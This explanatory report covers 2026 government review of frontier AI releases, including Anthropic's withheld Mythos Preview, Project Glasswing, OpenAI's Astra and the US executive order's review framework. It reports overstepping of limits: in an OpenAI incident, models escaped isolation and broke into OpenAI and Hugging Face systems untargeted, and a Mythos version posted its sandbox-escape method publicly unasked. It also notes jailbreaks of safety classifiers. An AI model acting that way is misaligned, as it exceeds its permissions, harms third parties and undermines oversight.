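# Government approval of frontier AI models and the effect of disclosures on release dates

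## How a frontier model reaches the public, and where governments can stop it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The developer usually chooses when to release a new model, but in 2026 some release dates have depended partly on governments. In June, OpenAI at first released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, on the Trump administration's recommendation, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

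Governments care about the release date because some of a model's abilities can be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who defend computer systems and the people who attack them, and advanced abilities in biology raise the same problem. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Much of the argument over release dates is about whether those safeguards are ready.

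### The stages of a release

The first stage is training. The developer pre-trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders generally learn about a training run only when the developer mentions it.

Employees then start using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version is often less restricted than the one customers will get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it read the company's code or launch training runs.

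Before launch the developer also lets outsiders try the model: early customers, specialist firms hired to attack it, and government testers. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both bodies unreleased versions of their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block misuse. The testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

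In a limited release, a developer gives a chosen group access to a model before, or instead of, the public. A model reaches general availability when any customer can use it. Anthropic used both kinds of release on the same day in June 2026, with a single underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

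A model can also launch before it is generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get it over the following week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

A model can be withdrawn even after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' documentation. Anthropic later restored access to both.

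### Five kinds of government control

The powers that governments hold over this sequence differ mainly in who has to prove something and who can make the other side wait.

| Control | What it is | Stage at which it acts | Burden of proof | Who controls the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (a licence) | The developer may not lawfully release without an authority's decision | Before release; in some proposals, before training | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The authority |
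| Filing or notification | The developer must give the authority set documents | Before general availability | The developer must complete the file; the authority must find grounds to object | The developer, once the file is in |
| Duty to publish | The developer must make safety information public | At launch, with later updates | The authority must show that the developer published too little or something false | The developer |
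| Voluntary testing | A government body tests the model with the developer's consent | Between internal use and general availability | Formally nobody; the testers must find any problem in the time they get | Formally the developer |
| Order to withdraw | The government takes a released model offline | After release | The government must have a legal ground; the developer must then make the case for restoring the model | The government |

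Approval is the most demanding requirement for a developer, because an authority that remains unsure can refuse it. It would naturally come just before wide release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a check at that point may come too late, because someone could steal or leak the model earlier, or the company might never release it widely and instead use it to develop products that it sells by other means. This is why a second licence has been proposed for the development stage.

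Filing requirements are harder to classify. China requires filing with the regulator before public launch, and the European Union requires a safety report before a model enters the market. Formally, a developer can launch once it has submitted its documents, but if the authority can refuse a file or keep asking for more, filing starts to work like approval. The burden on the developer also depends on what the file must contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that some regulatory frameworks require companies to justify deploying a model, which is more demanding than listing test results.

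California and New York require developers to publish disclosures, but this requirement does not by itself stop or delay a release. It has its effect later, when outsiders can compare what a developer said with what its model did.

Practice differs most from the formal rules in voluntary testing. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks certain developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6 (The Information, cited by McNeal). Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers do not release without approval even though no law requires it. The word "formally" in the table is important because a developer that wants government contracts, or fears a harsher rule, may not feel free to set its own release date.

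When a government orders a developer to withdraw a model, the burden is on the government at first but tends to shift to the developer. The developer loses more customers each day the model is offline, while the officials who gave the order can wait until they are satisfied.

### System cards, thresholds and three kinds of disclosure

Nearly all of these controls depend on information that the developer holds. Much of what the public sees of this information comes from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains why the company released one model in two forms and reports its pre-deployment tests. Developers can also update a card after launch. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on 29 September, almost four weeks after release, to cover a new line of always-on agents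 that run on the model.

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards or review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

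OpenAI's release of Astra shows how this works. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and it slowed development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration voluntarily. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching even the highest threshold therefore led to conditions on the release rather than a ban.

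The developer also judges whether it has met those conditions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out. This is sensible, because a model may have an ability that a test fails to bring out. It also means that when a company announces that a model has passed a threshold, it may be relying on suspicion as much as on measurement.

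OpenAI's August statement about Astra was a capability disclosure, in which a developer tells a government or the public what a model can do, including dangerous abilities and autonomous action. Before release, the developer is often the only possible source of this information.

Anyone with access to a model can report that its safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic made a small report of this kind itself when it launched Fable 5. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty scheme had produced no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic added that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it aims to make them slow and costly. If that is right, how much a bypass unlocks, and how easily, matters more than whether one exists. These details are especially important for Fable 5, because its safeguards were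 the main difference between it and the restricted Mythos 5. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #173*, the Trump administration gave a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it had heard about from Amazon, as its reason for acting against the model.

An incident report is an account, given to an authority or the public, of harm or unintended action involving a model. The model does not have to be on sale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that began in the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that nobody had told them to target.

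These disclosures often arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for more urgent safety work, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

### Counting the days

From here on, "delay" means the number of days between the developer's planned release date and general availability. For a model already released, it means the number of days the model is offline.

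Time offline is fairly easy to measure, because customers notice when a service stops and when it returns. A release delay is harder to measure because it requires a planned date. Developers seldom publish one, since plans slip and competitors would learn what is coming. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI would say only that Astra was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release timing was already unclear when the company slowed the model in August. Astra was probably late, but the delay can't be calculated without a public planned date. The same is true of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a company statement quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

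Some delay figures come only from the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October, while defending the company's safety record, that it had held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. The figure may well be accurate, but it deserves less weight than a delay measured from a previously announced release date.

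Reports can also differ on what was delayed. In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described several holds at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), says that Anthropic
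postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. The TechCrunch version looks more likely, because the passage Johnson quotes from Amodei mentions a pause in general releases and a separate limit on internal use but gives no length for either. Starting training six weeks late may not delay the launch by the same amount, so the figure can't be treated as a release delay.

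The day count misses some limits on access, because a model released on time but in a narrower form counts as zero days late. Fable 5 was available at launch, but most questions about biology and chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so biologists were still waiting to use Fable 5 for most questions in their field.

It also leaves out the developer's own use of the model, which can continue while the public waits. Most legal duties begin when a model is made available to outsiders, and Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. Under a federal bill they examine, enforcement would begin only at external release. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), though Kwon and Casper read some of its provisions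 as suggesting that it does. California asks for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but this reporting does not stop the work.

A developer can restrict its own use of a model, as Anthropic did when it limited staff use of one model while it improved its monitoring, but it then loses some of the benefit of using it. Anthropic used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of its development, and its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the preview version, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer that holds back a release loses sales, but it can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

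## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds a model because of what it can do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software first.

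No authority ordered Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, and the company's own rules didn't require it. The model's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It withheld the model because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the policy did not cover.

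### What the tests found

Some of Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be useful. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. CyberGym, a harder test, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a general description. Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

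The gap was far larger for exploits. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits, with five attempts per group. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 successes. Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The test left out the layer that isolates Firefox from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a real user's machine. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since fixed, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the researchers excluded them.

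Another comparison covered roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash a model could cause, with the fifth step meaning complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6's highest result was the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs.

The model did much of this work alone. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and told the model in one paragraph to find an unknown vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked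 the model for exploits in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

This last result matters a lot for the release decision because it means an attacker would need less skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks concerned them most.

The UK AI Security Institute tested this more directly, and its results don't depend on Anthropic's grading. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty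 for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

Mythos Preview was less impressive at open-ended work. In an outside group's test of AI research, it rediscovered four of five key ideas from an unpublished project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Only one of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model probably did worse at research because the results are harder to check. It can quickly see whether a program crashes and keep trying until it succeeds, but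 a research idea may take weeks to prove wrong.

The model's independence also caused problems. When a tester told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message, it did. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its limited release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work on their own systems and open-source software.

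Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company promised a public report within 90 days. It monitored partners' use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, so that defenders could use the model fully. The protection therefore came mostly from choosing the users. This failed on the day of the announcement, when a few unauthorised people in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

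By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these severity ratings were the model's own estimates, but Anthropic had a sample from widely used open-source projects checked, mostly by outside security firms. Of the 1,752 flaws in the sample that the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real and 62.4%, or 1,094, were confirmed as high or critical. At launch, Carlini and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The larger sample suggests that the model exaggerates severity more than the launch figure implied.

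Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reporting.

### From the announcement to Fable 5

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The announcement came 42 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, after another 63 days. The total is 105 days, or about three and a half months, close to the four months that Amodei later gave. None of these periods counts as a release delay, because Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

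During this time, Anthropic tested safeguards on a weaker model. It released Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April with safeguards that automatically blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests, and had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Security professionals could apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

Fable 5 had broader protection, with classifiers that covered the various stages of a cyberattack as well as exploit writing. As with biology questions, the classifiers passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in tests that did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. The company also began keeping all customer traffic on models of this class for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

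Anthropic's view of its safeguards changed quickly. In the May update, it said that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated this on 2 June and added that good safeguards had to be both strong and precise. A week later, Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough for a general release. The most likely explanation is that it gave up on precision for the time being. It admitted at launch that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and that it had accepted this to release sooner. Outsiders can't tell how much stronger the safeguards also became in that week.

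### How Washington responded

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

At first, the White House negotiated to use Mythos Preview in federal agencies, even though the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Amodei met White House officials on 17 April.

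The government came closest to controlling access at the end of that month. Lowenkron and Anderson report that officials told Anthropic they opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations. One reported worry was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. The objection concerned access for partners rather than the public, and no order was reported. It may still have had an effect, since Anthropic announced its next expansion, to about 150 new organisations, only on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others.

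By then officials were discussing rules for all developers. On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of models before release. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. The next day the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump's order, signed on 2 June, instead made review voluntary.

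Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up existing work on AI policy, which seems about right. A source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that a related plan, for testing models before government use, was under way before the announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in late April with similar abilities, also made it harder to treat Mythos as an isolated case.

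### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI dealt with the same problem differently. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, then offered versions with fewer restrictions to people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software.
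- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks that test a system's defences.

The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, opened as a limited preview on 7 May. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore limited who could use a model that refuses less, whereas Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its capabilities.

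GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on at least one test. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not give everyone an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview.

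Anthropic's later releases look more like OpenAI's approach. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to the programme.

### Was Anthropic right to hold the model back?

The main argument for withholding the model is that defenders needed a head start. The model finds a flaw in hours, but people take weeks to fix it, and everyone who uses the software is exposed in between. A public release in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws while defenders were still getting started. Anthropic also published its reasons and test results in detail, although it was not selling the model to the public.

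But the head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks after the announcement, although some partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement. How much this weakens the case depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

A more cynical view is that the announcement was marketing. Anthropic told customers, banks and governments that it had a model too powerful to sell, and the free credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive product. Outsiders could not check most of the claims at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which can later show that it had the documents in April, but not whether their contents are sound.

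The main claims have held up fairly well since then. UK AISI's tests were independent, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which compares about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, finds a major advance in writing exploits. These results are evidence against exaggeration, but they don't show why Anthropic withheld the model. Giving up public sales looks like a real sacrifice, but if Anthropic was as short of computing power as officials reportedly feared, it could not have served many more customers anyway. I put little weight on motive here, because an accurate warning is useful even if it also promotes the company.

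The objection about defenders is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had given about 50 of them access. European institutions had to wait for access, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the European Commission did not confirm an agreement until 1 June. In early May the EU was still in contact with Anthropic about testing the region's banks, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

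Anthropic replies that flaws are already being found faster than they can be fixed. If volunteers can't keep up with the reports they have, giving more people access would mostly add to the backlog. It also says that public models can already find many vulnerabilities. But the argument about volunteers applies mainly to open-source software. Companies used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this went faster largely because they were fixing their own code. A bank or hospital outside Glasswing could have done the same with a better model, so the wait was a real disadvantage for organisations like these.

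## The US order of June 2026 and its unpublished review framework

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own that Mythos Preview was too capable for ordinary release and chose who would get the model first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, lets federal officials take part in both decisions if the developer agrees. Much of the order concerns the security of the government's computer systems, but Section 3 deals with releases. Officials spent the two months after the signing writing a framework to implement that section, which the White House has not published.

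### How section 3 works

Three departments share the work under the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, although CAISI belongs to it. The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

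1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and fix the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer with a model in development can ask the government whether the model is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
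3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners and later, if it wishes, to the public.

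Taken literally, the order's wording on the second step has the NSA director determine the threshold but does not name who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as doing both. That is probably how it works in practice, since few people outside the NSA could run secret tests.

The last two steps resemble Project Glasswing, but with government officials involved. In April the White House objected informally when Anthropic wanted to add partners, and the order gives officials a regular role in such decisions. Under Section 2, CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". Most organisations of these kinds had to wait for access under Glasswing, and the order does not guarantee it.

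Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves all their other legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which did not breach the clause. Section 5 also rules out any right that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue for a breach of the order if a review ran to 40 days.

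### Where the 30 days end

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often give public release as the end point. Forlini (2026) does so in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and CBS News gives a similar summary in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the government and the partners share one 30-day period before the public launch.

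The difference could be large, because the order sets no length for the partners' access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available to approved customers for 13 days in June and July before its general release. With 30 days of government access first, the public would have waited 43 days. Glasswing's partners had officially had Mythos Preview for 63 days when Fable 5 came out, so the same addition would have made that wait 93 days. Neither model went through the framework, which did not exist yet.

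But 30 days is also a maximum, and a review may add no delay if the developer is still finishing its own tests. A developer that expects a review can plan a later launch, and the wait will then not appear as a delay, even if the model was ready weeks earlier.

A May draft of the order, which Trump did not sign, had a 90-day period. Early that month, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and Hassett had compared the process to drug approval. The signed order does not explain why its period is shorter. However, its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to contain security risks without losing the technology race to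 China. The most likely reason is therefore that 90 days seemed too long a delay for developers. GPT-5.5 had followed Mythos Preview within weeks, so a developer that waited three months could lose its lead before selling anything.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August an official said that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

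Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources who attended that meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the fullest account. A covered frontier model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to itself. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither term is clearly defined.

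These conditions don't quite match the order, which measures only cyber ability. The classified threshold may contain the missing detail, but officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". A company planning its next model therefore can't determine on its own whether it will face a review.

The meaning of "state of the art" also changes as models improve. If officials apply the words literally, a model that needed review in August might not need it a year later, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. A fixed threshold of ability wouldn't have this problem, and the order appears to call for one. How officials combine the two standards is unknown.

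During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office runs the process. 高 reports that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of AI oversight. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the work jointly with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This shared leadership could slow a decision, since a developer would have no single person to ask for one.

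Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, it is the most burdensome part of the framework, because the developer would lose some of its internal use of the model as well as sales. But the reported wording could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access.

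Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. This makes the results more useful, because testers see roughly the model and safeguards that customers will get. It also makes the review harder to run alongside other work, because a company has less left to do on a nearly finished model than on an early version it is still training.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. There have been no reports since then of its publication or revision. The administration has added other arrangements alongside it. In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*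 that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

An AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In early December the White House published dates for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the published dates is tied to a model's release.

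### The exemption for open models

Dahlkamp and colleagues reported on 5 August that the framework would not apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. According to Axios, the framework also has a clause under which nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

One practical reason is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have little cause to cooperate with a voluntary American review. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Dahlkamp and colleagues add that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

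The exemption is harder to defend for open models made in the United States. A developer can take a closed model offline or tighten its safeguards after launch, but it can't recall open weights that people have already copied. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals. A check before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The exemption does little harm while open models remain well behind the frontier, but it would matter a good deal once one of them could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview did in April.

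Nolan reports that the exemption could help developers trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. But some people in the industry fear that customers will instead prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

### Licensing without a statute

The longest case against the framework is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence but argues that several together did, mainly the June export controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, when the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch, as Axios reported. OpenAI had agreed to them, but it had just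 seen what could happen to a competitor. In Conner's view, the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them, though Congress never gave it that authority.

Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the order a de facto and involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of soft compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

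The administration's answer is in the order itself, which uses the word "voluntary" and rules out a compulsory licence. Just Security points out that the president could not have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Critics worry that informal pressure avoids court review. A developer can challenge a permit requirement in court, but if it has agreed to wait, a judge has little to rule on. The developer also has good reason not to sue a government that regulates it, buys from it and can restrict its exports.

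Most of Conner's evidence is from June and early July, before the framework was finished. It shows that the government was willing to stop a release, but not that officials would punish a developer for declining a review under the August framework. The case would be weaker if a leading developer declined a review, launched on schedule and faced no penalty. Still, the export controls were real, and a sensible company would take them into account whatever the framework contains. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June, but there is not yet enough evidence to treat it as more than a well-founded suspicion for the period since August.

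Conner's fears of abuse are more speculative. He worries that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would not know if it had. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to hold hearings and then grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

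The order may make a formal licence easier to introduce later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", but that the benchmark provides what a compulsory system would need most, a government measure of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could keep the tests and make the review compulsory.

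### Who gains from secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the White House would broadcast it to everyone. The administration has offered little other explanation, and Forlini could not establish whether the motive for withholding it was national security or a wish to avoid comment from outside experts.

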